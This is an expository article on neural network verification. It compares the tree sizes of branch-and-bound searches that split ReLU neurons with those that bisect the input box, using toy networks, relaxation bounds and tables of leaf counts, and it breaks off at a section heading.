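# Tree size in neural network verification: splitting ReLUs versus splitting the input domain

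## The verification problem and the two ways to split it

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. Testing can't establish this because it covers only the inputs that someone tried. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof, and it is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or an input that breaks the requirement. Complete verifiers split the problem into cases until each case is easy. They can split by ranges of the input or by the on/off state of single neurons. The number of cases can range from one to more than a billion, and it largely determines whether a proof is feasible.

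Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result z through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each of the d input coordinates that may vary has an interval of allowed values, so the allowed inputs form a box.

A requirement may concern several outputs, but Bunel, Lu and colleagues reduce it to a single number in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2020). If the requirement on the outputs y is c·y > b, they append a layer with weights c and bias −b, whose one output is positive exactly when the requirement holds. If several such inequalities must all hold, the new output is the minimum of their c·y − b values; if at least one must hold, it is the maximum. Minimum and maximum can be built from ReLUs, so the result is an ordinary ReLU network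 f, and the task is to show that f(x) > 0 for every x in the box. Verification is then a minimisation problem, and the property is true if the minimum of f over the box is positive. This minimum is the margin, δ.

Their toy example has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons. Its output is −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and the property to verify is that this output stays above −5. Folding the threshold into the output gives f = 5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), which equals 5 − |x₁ + x₂|. The minimum of f is 1, at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so the property holds with margin 1.

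ReLUs are the reason a verifier usually cannot determine immediately whether the property holds on the input box. Suppose it has computed that the input zⱼ of neuron j stays within a range [lⱼ, uⱼ] on this box. If lⱼ ≥ 0, the neuron is active and outputs its input unchanged. If uⱼ ≤ 0, it is inactive and outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and it acts on the box as an affine function (linear plus a constant). If lⱼ < 0 < uⱼ, the neuron is unstable. The symbol u, without a subscript, denotes the number of unstable neurons. This number depends on the computed ranges as well as on the network, since looser ranges leave more neurons unstable.

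### Lower bounds from a relaxed network

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced each unstable ReLU by three linear inequalities on its output aⱼ:

aⱼ ≥ 0,  aⱼ ≥ zⱼ,  aⱼ ≤ uⱼ(zⱼ − lⱼ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ).

The first two follow the ReLU's graph from below, and the third is the straight line joining the graph's end points. Together they enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph over that range, which is why this is called the triangle relaxation.

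The top edge is furthest above the true ReLU at zⱼ = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the triangle allows anything up to −uⱼlⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ). This gap is r/2 for a symmetric range [−r, r]. For a lopsided range, it is close to the distance from zero to the nearer endpoint, so [−0.1, 4] gives a gap a little under 0.1. A neuron whose range barely crosses zero therefore adds little error, and halving both ends of a range halves its gap.

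Whether a proof succeeds depends on the gap at the output, which is the difference between the true minimum of f on a subproblem and the computed lower bound. In a network with a single hidden layer, an output aⱼ that is too high lowers the bound only if its weight wⱼ in the last layer is negative, so the relaxation gap is at most the sum of |wⱼ| · (−uⱼlⱼ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ) over the unstable neurons with negative weights. If that sum is smaller than δ, the bound proves the property without any splitting. The bound can also prove the property when the sum is larger. In the toy example, both neurons have range [−4, 4] and gap 2, so the sum is 4 against a margin of 1. But the two top edges add up to (z + 4)/2 + (−z + 4)/2 = 4 for every z = x₁ + x₂, so the bound is 5 − 4 = 1, which equals the true minimum. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent numbers between 0 and 4 and gives a bound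 of only 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, so a verifier using it would have to split.

One way to compute the bound is linear programming, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. The linear program has a variable for every neuron's input and output, an equation for each weighted sum, and the three inequalities for each unstable ReLU. Every actual run of the network satisfies these constraints, so the program's minimum cannot exceed the true one. Ehlers also uses linear programs to narrow the ranges, by minimising and maximising each neuron's input in turn, drawing smaller triangles from the new ranges, and repeating. Extra linear constraints are easy to add to a linear program, which matters once splitting begins. The method is slow because it solves two programs for every neuron whose range needs narrowing, and because the solvers run poorly on graphics processors.

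Fast bound propagation avoids the solver. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard version, CROWN, which keeps the top edge of the triangle but replaces the two lower edges with one line, aⱼ ≥ αⱼzⱼ, with a slope αⱼ between 0 and 1. Working backwards from the output, CROWN replaces each aⱼ with the lower line if its coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. It then replaces zⱼ with the weighted sum that defines it, and repeats both steps layer by layer until it reaches the input. The result is an affine function p·x + q that lies below f on the whole box. Its minimum over a box with centre m and half-widths εᵢ is p·m − Σ|pᵢ|εᵢ + q. Every slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune the slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any point. The computation is a series of matrix products, and according to *Bridging Control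 with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) put the layer-by-layer relaxation methods into one framework and showed that none of them can give tighter bounds than the optimal layer-wise convex relaxation. Splitting is one way to get tighter bounds than that.

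### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch and bound is an old optimisation method. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) brought it to this field as a common description of tools that looked quite different, including Reluplex and Ehlers's Planet, which both came from automated logical reasoning.

The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first holds only the original problem. It picks a subproblem, splits it into two, and computes a lower bound on f for each part. If the bound is above zero, the part cannot contain a violation and the verifier prunes it. Otherwise, the verifier adds the part to the list. The verifier also evaluates f at actual points and stops if it finds a negative value, since that is a violation. If the list becomes empty, the property is true.

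The subproblems form a tree, with the original problem as its root and the pruned parts as its leaves. Tree size is the total number of subproblems. If every split produces two parts, a tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 subproblems. When the property is true, the verifier must eventually close every open subproblem, so the order in which it picks them does not change the tree size, as long as the choice of split depends only on the subproblem being split.

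Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, set out the two kinds of split side by side:

- An input split selects one coordinate and cuts its interval in two, usually in the middle. Both parts are boxes again.
- A ReLU split, or activation split, selects an unstable neuron. One part takes it as inactive (zⱼ ≤ 0, output 0), the other as active (zⱼ ≥ 0, output zⱼ).

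A verifier may split a ReLU or the input domain at any step, even within one tree. After at most u ReLU splits along a branch, no unstable neuron remains, so f is affine on the resulting region and a linear program finds its minimum exactly. Input splitting ends when the boxes are small enough for the relaxation gap to fall below the margin, without a final exact solve.

### What a split does for the bounds

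An input split narrows the box, which can narrow the range of every neuron that depends on the chosen coordinate. If we cut the toy example at x₁ = 0 and keep the half with x₁ ≥ 0, the first neuron's range shrinks from [−4, 4] to [−2, 4] and the second's from [−4, 4] to [−4, 2], so each gap drops from 2 to 4/3. The verifier finds these ranges by running the same bound computation on the smaller box. An input split also never produces an empty subproblem.

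A ReLU split removes the whole gap of one neuron. If the verifier recomputes the ranges, those in later layers may also shrink, since a neuron fixed as inactive now outputs zero. Ranges in the same layer or earlier layers can shrink only if the verifier uses the constraint that the split adds, zⱼ ≥ 0 or zⱼ ≤ 0. In the toy example, fixing the first neuron as active means x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The second neuron's input, −x₁ − x₂, then cannot be positive, so that neuron is stable too. A bounding method that uses only the input box, which the split does not change, still computes [−4, 4] for the second neuron and does not detect that it is stable.

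Plain CROWN ignores the split constraints, which can loosen its bounds. Wang and colleagues point out that such a method also cannot recognise many of the subproblems that are empty because their combination of neuron states is impossible. The search may then be unable to close these subproblems without a separate check by linear programming. Their method, β-CROWN, attaches a multiplier β ≥ 0 to each split constraint and carries it through the backward substitution. With optimal slopes and multipliers, and the neurons' ranges held fixed, β-CROWN reaches the same bound as the linear program.

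The condition about fixed ranges matters because the computed ranges of the hidden neurons' inputs, called intermediate bounds, determine every triangle in the relaxation. A verifier can refresh these bounds by recomputing them after a split, or freeze them at their root values. With frozen bounds, a ReLU split still improves the final bound on f, but the triangles of all the other neurons stay as large as they were at the root. Bunel and colleagues compared the two policies on shrinking boxes around the minimum of f. Refreshing gave clearly higher lower bounds, and the difference was greater on a deeper network. They also found that the computation needed to refresh every bound can outweigh the benefit.

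Large-scale verifiers mostly keep the bounds on hidden neurons fixed instead of recomputing them for each subproblem. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the number of hidden neurons, which exceeds the number of outputs by orders of magnitude, since each neuron needs its own bounds. It reports that a full recomputation takes up to 10 seconds per subproblem on a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. As a compromise, its method keeps each neuron's existing affine bounds and minimises them again over the part of the input box that satisfies the new constraints. Relaxed clipping, the faster variant, first shrinks the box to the smallest one that still contains everything a constraint allows. Re-evaluating the ranges then takes 0.3 seconds on the same network. Complete clipping applies the constraints directly to each selected neuron.

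Relaxed and complete clipping give different results on the toy example. The constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 cuts off half of the square, but the smallest box around the remaining triangle is the original square, so relaxed clipping does not shrink the box. Complete clipping finds that −x₁ − x₂ is at most 0. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), that year's winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, added clipping for both kinds of split. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still describes α,β-CROWN as based on bound propagation, branch and bound, and split constraints.

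Because of these choices, a smaller tree does not always mean a shorter running time. Running time is the total time spent on all subproblems, and a tighter bound usually makes the tree smaller but each subproblem slower. On nn4sys, a benchmark from the competition, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems from 4.4 million to 2.1 million, but the total time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. On one image network, β-CROWN explored about 200 times as many branches as a verifier based on linear programs, yet took a twentieth of the time. The slower verifier reached the one-hour limit on 36 of 100 properties, which held down its branch count. Tree size is the better measure for theory because it does not depend on hardware or code quality. Comparing two tree sizes is fair only if the bounding method is the same or the comparison accounts for the difference in time per subproblem.

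### The finished tree as a proof

When a verifier reports that a property is true, the user has to trust a large program that does millions of rounded calculations. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) address this in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* by storing the tree as a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

Their small example has two inputs, x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. A first neuron receives x₁ − x₂, a second receives −2 times the first one's output, and the second neuron's output is the network's. The claim is that this output never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The tree splits on the first neuron and, where that neuron is active, on the second, which makes three leaves:

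- First neuron inactive: this needs x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- First active, second inactive: the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
- Both active: the first outputs at least 1, so the second receives at most −2, but an active neuron needs an input of at least 0.

Each contradiction follows from adding up multiples of the linear constraints at that leaf. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution, so the certificate needs only a short list of numbers at each leaf. The checker traverses the tree, confirms that each split covers both states of its neuron, and computes the sum at each leaf. In tests on collision avoidance networks, it checked more than 1.46 million leaves and rejected 77. An independent solver then confirmed that the constraints at all 77 were contradictory.

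An input-splitting tree can also serve as a proof if its leaf boxes cover the original box and the lower bound on each is positive. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) classifies α,β-CROWN by its certificate, a partition of the problem with a bound from the relaxation at each node. The proof tree copies the search tree, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes, so tree size is also the number of nodes in the proof.

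A false property can be refuted without a tree, by a single input with f(x) ≤ 0, which can be checked by running the network once. Isac and colleagues connect this asymmetry between false and true properties to complexity theory. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so violations always have short proofs. A method that also gave short proofs of every true property would settle a major open question by showing that NP = coNP. For a false property, the length of the search depends on where the violations lie and how soon the verifier looks there. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) studies the order in which the verifier explores branches, which can make a great difference. The first sampled point may end the search, or the verifier may work through almost the whole tree before it finds a violation.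 Only a true property forces the verifier to close every branch, so bounds on tree size apply to true properties.

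## Three small networks whose trees can be counted by hand

The three networks below are artificial. Each consists of pairs of identical ReLUs, with one ReLU in each pair added to the output and the other subtracted. The pairs cancel, so the true output is a constant, the margin δ. Bunel and colleagues built larger test networks, called TwinStream, on the same principle. In a TwinStream network, two streams of layers with the same weights receive the same input, and the last layer subtracts one stream from the other and adds a positive constant. A program that looked for duplicate neurons could reduce any of these networks to a constant before the search began. They are useful because the true minimum is δ on every subproblem, so a subproblem closes exactly when its relaxation gap is below δ.

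Suppose one pair has input z in the range [l, u], where l < 0 < u. Let a be the output of the added copy and b the output of the subtracted copy. In the real network a − b = 0, but in the linear program a and b can differ because each has its own triangle. At the lower bound, a equals its true value, max(0, z), and b is on the top edge of its triangle. The pair therefore has the same gap as a single ReLU, −ul/(u − l) at z = 0, and all of it comes from the subtracted copy.

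All the counts below use the triangle relaxation, solved exactly as a linear program that includes the split constraints. A bound of exactly zero does not close a subproblem, because the property is f > 0.

### Network A: a kink that runs diagonally across the box

The first network has two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.1 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

Here z = x₁ + x₂ has range [−2, 2], so the gap at the root is 1. The lower bound is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, which is negative, so the verifier has to split.

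Suppose the verifier splits the subtracted ReLU. In the inactive part, b = 0 and a is at least 0, so the bound is 0.1. In the active part, b = z and a is at least z, so the bound is again 0.1. Both parts close, and the tree has 2 leaves and 3 subproblems. This works even if it keeps the root's intermediate bounds.

With frozen bounds, splitting the added ReLU is less useful. The subtracted copy keeps its triangle over [−2, 2], and z = 0 belongs to both parts, so both still have the bound −0.9. Each part then needs a split on the subtracted copy, which makes 4 leaves. With refreshed bounds, it does not matter which copy is split, because the constraint z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0 makes both copies stable.

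In *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020), Anderson, Ma and colleagues proved a general version of this for networks with one layer of ReLUs. Their upper limit on the relaxation gap is the sum given in the previous section, with one term for each unstable neuron that has a negative output weight. Cutting the input set along the hyperplane where a neuron's input is zero removes exactly that neuron's term, so their rule is to cut along the neuron with the largest term. They tested the rule on a small flower classifier with four inputs and three ReLU outputs, around each of ten different input points. The rule's cut proved robustness in all ten cases. Cutting along either of the other two neurons proved it in none, and one of those cuts gave the same bound as no cut, as a split on the added copy does in network A.

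Anderson and colleagues also criticised earlier partitioning methods for only halving boxes along the coordinate axes. Network A shows how much this restriction can increase tree size. Longest-edge bisection cuts the longest side of a box in the middle, and here it cuts x₁ first when the sides are equal. The kink lies on the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 0. A square of side s with this line along its diagonal has z in [−s, s] and a gap of s/2. One cut turns it into two rectangles, with ranges [−s, s/2] and [−s/2, s], each with a gap of s/3. Cutting both rectangles gives four squares. Two of these touch the line only at a corner, so their neurons are stable and both squares close. The other two have side s/2 and again have the line along their diagonal.

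| Cuts made | Box size | Boxes | Largest gap | Leaves at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 × 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/2 × 1 | 4 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 8 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 1/4 × 1/2 | 8 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/4 × 1/4 | 16 | 0.125 | 8 |
| 7 | 1/8 × 1/4 | 16 | 0.083 | 16 |

The tree has 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 leaves and 59 subproblems. More than half of the leaves are boxes along the diagonal that close only because they are small enough to bring the gap below 0.1, so their number depends on the margin δ. With δ = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same procedure needs 382 leaves, while ReLU splitting still needs 2.

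The difficulty comes from the direction of the kink. If both ReLUs had the input x₁ alone, the first cut would fall exactly on the kink and finish the proof. With the input x₁ − 0.3, bisection would never cut exactly at the kink, but 4 leaves would still be enough, because only one interval at each level contains the kink and that interval's gap is below 0.1 once its width is 1/4.

In higher dimensions, the diagonal kink requires many more small boxes. Let z be the sum of d inputs, each in [−1, 1]. The kink is a flat surface of dimension d − 1, and the small boxes have to cover it. In *Cells in the box and a hyperplane*, Bárány and Frankl (2020) counted how many cells of a grid such a surface can cross. On an n × n chessboard, a line crosses at most 2n − 1 cells. In d dimensions, the maximum is V_d · n^(d−1) to leading order, where V₂ = 2, V₃ = 9/4, V₄ = 8/3, and V_d always lies between √d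 and √(2d). The worst direction has equal weights on all coordinates, as in network A. Network A's surface crosses somewhat fewer cells than the maximum because it passes exactly through grid corners (n cells instead of 2n − 1 in the plane), but the number still grows as n^(d−1).

In three dimensions with δ = 0.1, bisection leaves 6 open cubes of side 1, then 24 of side 1/2, then 96 of side 1/4. The number of open cubes quadruples each time the side halves, whereas the number of open squares in the plane only doubled. The finished tree has 572 leaves, or 476 if a bound of exactly zero were acceptable. In five dimensions, about 78,000 cubes of side 1/8 still have a gap of 0.15, and each needs at least one more cut, so the tree has more than 150,000 leaves, compared with 2 for ReLU splitting in every dimension.

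Part of this growth occurs because the range of z widens with d while the margin stays at 0.1. Dividing the weights by d keeps the range at [−1, 1] and makes the numbers smaller, but they still grow exponentially in d.

### Network B: a hundred kinks on one line

The second network has a single input x between −1 and 1, and 100 pairs:

f(x) = 0.1 + (1/100) · Σᵢ [ReLU(x − tᵢ) − ReLU(x − tᵢ)],

with kinks tᵢ at −0.99, −0.97, and so on up to 0.99. It has 200 unstable neurons, a hundred times as many as network A.

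At the root, the top edge of each triangle runs from x = −1 to x = 1. The gap of a pair with kink t, before the weight of 1/100, depends on x:

- (1 − t)(1 + x)/2 if x ≤ t,
- (1 + t)(1 − x)/2 if x ≥ t.

This is a tent that rises from zero at x = −1 to its peak at the kink and falls back to zero at x = 1. The average of the 100 tents is very nearly (1 − x²)/4, which is largest at x = 0, so the gap at the root is 0.25 and the bound is −0.15. The formula of Anderson and colleagues averages the separate peaks instead, which gives about 0.33. This overestimates the gap by a third, because x cannot be at every kink at once.

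One cut at x = 0 finishes the proof. On the half-interval [0, 1], the 50 pairs with negative kinks are stable and have no gap. Each of the other 50 has a range half as wide as before, and the tallest tent drops from about 0.5 to about 0.25. The combined gap is about x(1 − x)/4, with a maximum of 0.0625 at x = 0.5, so the bound is 0.0375. The same holds on [−1, 0] by symmetry. Halving the interval cuts the gap to a quarter because half the neurons become stable and the tents of the rest form the original pattern at half the size. With δ = 0.01, three rounds of halving, which produce 8 leaves, would be enough.

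Whether ReLU splitting can do as well depends on whether the verifier refreshes the intermediate bounds. Suppose first that it does. Splitting the subtracted ReLU with its kink at 0.01 gives the parts x ≤ 0.01 and x ≥ 0.01, which are almost the same two half-intervals as before. When the verifier recomputes the ranges of all the other neurons under the new constraint, about half of them become stable in each part, and the gaps are about 0.064 and 0.061. The tree again has 2 leaves.

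Now suppose the verifier freezes the bounds. The split still restricts x and removes the gap of the pair it splits, but all the other triangles keep their full width. At x = 0 the first split removes only 0.99/200, or about 0.005, from a gap of 0.25. To get below 0.1, the verifier must remove more than 0.15. A split on a pair with kink t removes (1 − |t|)/200 at x = 0, so the verifier does best by splitting the pairs with kinks nearest to zero. The nearest 36 remove 0.1476, which is not enough, and the nearest 37 remove 0.15075. Every finished tree has a leaf that contains x = 0, and the path to that leaf must have at least 37 splits.

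A tree with a path of 37 splits has at least 38 leaves, because each split also creates a branch off the path that must close. To get an upper limit, suppose that the verifier splits the 38 kinks nearest to zero on every branch. This reduces the gap to about 0.096 everywhere. The 38 kinks divide the line into 39 intervals, so only 39 leaves contain inputs. The others are empty because they combine constraints such as x ≥ 0.05 and x ≤ 0.03, which make the linear program infeasible. Including these, the tree has at most 742 leaves, far fewer than 2^37. With frozen bounds, the tree therefore has between 38 and 742 leaves instead of 2. If the margin were 0.01, the path through x = 0 would need at least 81 splits.

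A verifier can avoid this without solving new linear programs for every neuron. In network B, each split constraint restricts x to an interval, so relaxed clipping, the faster method of Zhou and colleagues, loses no information. After a split at 0.01, the new box is [−1, 0.01] or [0.01, 1], and the verifier can compute every range from that box. In network A, relaxed clipping would leave the box unchanged, as in the toy example of the previous section.

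### Network C: twenty pairs with separate inputs

The third network has 20 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and a pair of ReLUs for every input:

f(x) = 1 + Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(xᵢ)].

The kinks are parallel to the sides of the box and lie in the middle of it, which is ideal for bisection. Each pair has a gap of 0.5. Since the inputs are separate, all 20 pairs can be at their kinks at the same time, so the gaps add up to 10 at the root. The true minimum is 1, so the root bound is −9.

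Splitting the subtracted ReLU of one pair removes its 0.5 in both parts. Cutting the input xᵢ at zero does the same, because both copies become stable. No split affects any other pair, even after recomputing the bounds, because the range of xⱼ does not depend on xᵢ. After 18 splits along a path, two untouched pairs remain and the bound is exactly 0. The 19th split raises it to 0.5. Every path therefore needs 19 splits, and both methods need 2^19 = 524,288 leaves.

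Cutting xᵢ somewhere other than zero does not help either, because a cut at zero already removes the pair's whole gap on both sides. If the verifier cuts at a point c between 0 and 1, the pair is stable where xᵢ ≥ c but still has a gap of c/(1 + c) in the other part.

The argument works for any number k of independent pairs, each with gap g. The gap at the root is k·g, and a single split can lower it by at most g in either part. A leaf must have a gap below δ, so it must lie more than (k·g − δ)/g = k − δ/g splits below the root. A binary tree in which every leaf is at least D splits deep has at least 2^D leaves. The tree therefore has at least

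2^(k − δ/g)

leaves, for ReLU splitting, input splitting or any mixture of the two. The exact exponent, if the root does not close at once, is the smallest whole number greater than k − δ/g. For network C, k − δ/g = 20 − 2 = 18, which gives 19. A search with half a million leaves is still practical, but each additional pair doubles it, and 40 pairs with the same margin would need 2^39, or about 550 billion.

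The margin δ affects the tree's size through the ratio δ/g, the number of pairs the verifier can leave unsplit. Doubling the margin of network C to 2 would remove two splits from every path and shrink the tree to a quarter of its size. If the pairs had different gaps, the verifier should split the pairs with the largest gaps first and stop when the remaining gaps sum to less than δ.

This doubling is a special case of a model from general optimisation. Le Bodic and Nemhauser (2015), in *An Abstract Model for Branching and its Application to Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each possible split by two fixed gains, l and r, which are the amounts by which it raises the bound in its two parts. The size of a tree that repeats one such split until it has closed a gap G follows from

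t(G) = 1 + t(G − l) + t(G − r), with t(G) = 1 for G ≤ 0.

If both gains equal g, the tree doubles in size each time the gap grows by g, as in network C. A split with gains of 10 and 10 needs a smaller tree than one with gains of 2 and 49 for gaps up to 40, but at a gap of 1,000 it needs a tree 323 million times larger. With gains of 2 and 49, the part that gains 49 closes after few further splits, so the tree has far fewer nodes than a full binary tree of the same depth.

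Real gains are not fixed. *Further Results on an Abstract Model for Branching* (2019) points out that a solver does not know them in advance and that they can be zero. With frozen bounds, splitting the added ReLU in network A gains nothing in either part. In network B, the first split gains about 0.19 with refreshed bounds, but without them it barely changes the maximum gap. The lower bound for independent pairs holds because their gains do have a fixed limit, since no earlier split can make a later one more effective.

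### Bounding each pair jointly

Network C has 524,288 leaves because the relaxation treats the two identical neurons in each pair separately. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses one such pair, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], as a toy example. The triangle relaxation gives the output a range of −0.5 to 0.5, although the true output is always 0. A multi-neuron relaxation, as described in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), instead encloses the inputs and outputs of several neurons together in the smallest convex region. The two neurons in a pair always have equal outputs, and mixing such points keeps the outputs equal, so they are equal throughout the region and the bound is exact. Network C then has a root bound of 1 and closes without a split. This takes 20 small joint relaxations,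 one for each pair, rather than one relaxation of all 40 neurons. Networks A and B close at the root in the same way.

Similar trees arise for useful functions, such as the maximum. The maximum of two inputs is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the square [0, 1]², the triangle relaxation gives it an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. Mao and colleagues build the maximum of d inputs by repeating this step d − 1 times. Splitting one ReLU always leaves two smaller maximum problems, which the triangle relaxation still cannot bound exactly, so the search goes through all 2^(d−1) combinations. A joint relaxation that includes x₂ adds the constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ and gives the exact bound at every step of the chain without splitting. Their search has to find the exact maximum, though, and a verifier that only needs to prove a threshold with some margin may be able to stop earlier.

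Joint relaxations do not make splitting unnecessary in general. Mao and colleagues proved that any layer-by-layer relaxation, even one that treats all the neurons of a layer jointly, can have arbitrarily large error on some networks. The same holds for relaxations that span several layers, as long as they cover less than some fixed fraction of the network's depth.

Their example is small enough to check by hand. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and the first layer computes

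u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, again with ReLUs. The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). No input gives u = (1, 1), and the true minimum of the output is 1. But (1, 1) is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so every convex region that contains those two points also contains (1, 1), where the output is 0. The root bound is therefore 0, and the property f > 0 is not yet proved. A single cut at x₂ = 0 puts the two points in different subproblems. The joint relaxation then gives a bound of 2/3 on each half, and the tree has 2 leaves.

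### The same neurons in other arrangements

| Leaves needed | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Unstable neurons | 2 | 200 | 40 |
| ReLU splitting, frozen bounds | 2 | 38 to 742 | 524,288 |
| ReLU splitting, refreshed bounds | 2 | 2 | 524,288 |
| Longest-edge bisection | 30 | 2 | 524,288 |
| Joint relaxation of each pair | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of unstable neurons is a poor predictor of these counts. Network B has five times as many as network C, but with refreshed bounds its tree is a quarter of a million times smaller. Tree size depends on how much each split tightens the bounds on the neurons it does not fix. In network B all the neurons depend on the same input, so a single split tightens the bounds on all of them. If each of its 100 pairs had its own input between −1 and 1, with the same weights and the same margin, each pair would have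 a gap of 0.005. The verifier could leave only 19 pairs unsplit, and it would need 2^81 leaves, about 2.4 × 10^24, with either method.

Frozen bounds discard this shared effect, and they lose more when the neurons have more in common. When the neurons have nothing in common, as in network C, refreshing the bounds doesn't make the tree smaller, and only a tighter relaxation does. A ReLU split in the first layer always cuts along that neuron's kink, whatever its angle. The size of a bisection tree depends on how the kinks lie relative to the coordinate axes, and with a diagonal kink it grows steeply with the number of inputs.

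The TwinStream experiments combine these effects. Bunel and colleagues generated 81 random-weight networks with 5 to 25 inputs and 2 to 5 layers, and gave each method two hours per property. Their two input-splitting methods did worst, which fits the result for network A, since random weights produce kinks at all angles. A commercial mixed-integer solver, which also branches on the state of each ReLU, did best.

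The best of Bunel and colleagues' own ReLU-splitting methods used linear programs to refresh the bounds of one layer and faster formulas for the rest. Refreshing every layer by linear programming did worse because each subproblem took too long. Using only the faster formulas also did worse, which Bunel and colleagues attribute to that version's rule for choosing the next neuron. The rule estimates the benefit of a split as if all other neurons stayed the same, but in a network made of twins, fixing one neuron can also fix its twin. These results are running times, not tree sizes, and Bunel and colleagues warn that networks with untrained weights may not be representative of real uses.

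## How large a ReLU-splitting tree can get

The size of a ReLU-splitting tree has two general upper limits. One depends only on the number u of unstable neurons. The other also depends on the geometry of the input box, which rules out most combinations of neuron states when there are few inputs. The tree for a particular property can be far smaller than either limit.

### At most 2^u leaves

A path from the root has at most u ReLU splits. After u splits, a linear program can solve the subproblem exactly. If the property is true, the subproblem then closes, either because the minimum of f is positive or because no input satisfies the split constraints. The tree is binary, so it has at most 2^u leaves.

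The maximum network of Mao and colleagues, which has d inputs and d − 1 ReLUs, can reach this limit. Its first ReLU compares x₁ with x₂, and each later one compares the maximum so far with the next input. Suppose the verifier has to prove that the maximum over [0, 1]^d stays below 1 + δ, with δ less than 0.5. If it splits the neurons from first to last, no subproblem closes early, because the triangle relaxation allows an output of at least 1.5 until the last neuron is split. The tree then has 2^(d−1) = 2^u leaves.

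That count depends on the order of the splits. Suppose the verifier starts with the last neuron instead. In the inactive part, x_d is at least as large as every other input, so the output is x_d and the subproblem closes, although the other d − 2 neurons are still unsplit. In the active part, the output is the maximum of the first d − 1 inputs, and the verifier can repeat the step. The resulting tree has d leaves, so with 21 inputs it has 21 leaves, compared with 1,048,576 for the previous order.

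*Learning to Split* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to choose the next neuron to split, has a toy example with a similar contrast. Splitting on one neuron produces an inactive branch that contradicts the property and closes immediately. Splitting on another only adds the constraint x₁ ≤ x₂ to one branch and x₁ ≥ x₂ to the other.

On some networks, the tree grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, whatever order the verifier splits them in. The k independent pairs of the previous section contain u = 2k unstable neurons, and verifying them takes at least 2^(k − δ/g) leaves, where g is the gap of one pair. For a fixed ratio δ/g, the number of leaves therefore grows at least in proportion to 2^(u/2).

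### Why the number of combinations is not a lower bound

In an appendix to *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou and colleagues state that any exact verifier that distinguishes ReLU states needs Ω(2^U) subproblems in the worst case, meaning at least a constant times 2^U, where U is the number of unstable neurons. They argue that U neurons with two states each have at most 2^U combinations.

This argument gives an upper bound on the number of combinations, but it doesn't show how many of them a verifier has to visit. The tree can be smaller than the number of combinations because the verifier may close a subproblem while many of its neurons are still unstable, and because many combinations may contain no input. Both effects occur in Network B of the previous section, which has 100 kinks on a line. It has 200 unstable neurons and therefore 2^200 combinations, but only 101 of these combinations contain more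 than isolated points, and with refreshed bounds the tree has 2 leaves.

Network B does not refute a worst-case statement, since another network could be harder. Proving such a statement requires a family of networks on which every possible tree is large. The independent pairs are such a family, but they give an exponent of about U/2 instead of U. The maximum network gives the full exponent only when the splits are poorly ordered.

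Zhou and colleagues also conclude that making ΔU neurons stable divides the worst-case search by 2^ΔU. This is true of the limit 2^U, but a particular tree may not shrink at all. In network C, which has 20 independent pairs, the whole gap comes from the subtracted neuron in each pair. If the 20 added neurons were stable, the limit would fall by a factor of about a million, from 2^40 to 2^20, but the tree would still have 524,288 leaves.

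### A second bound from the number of regions

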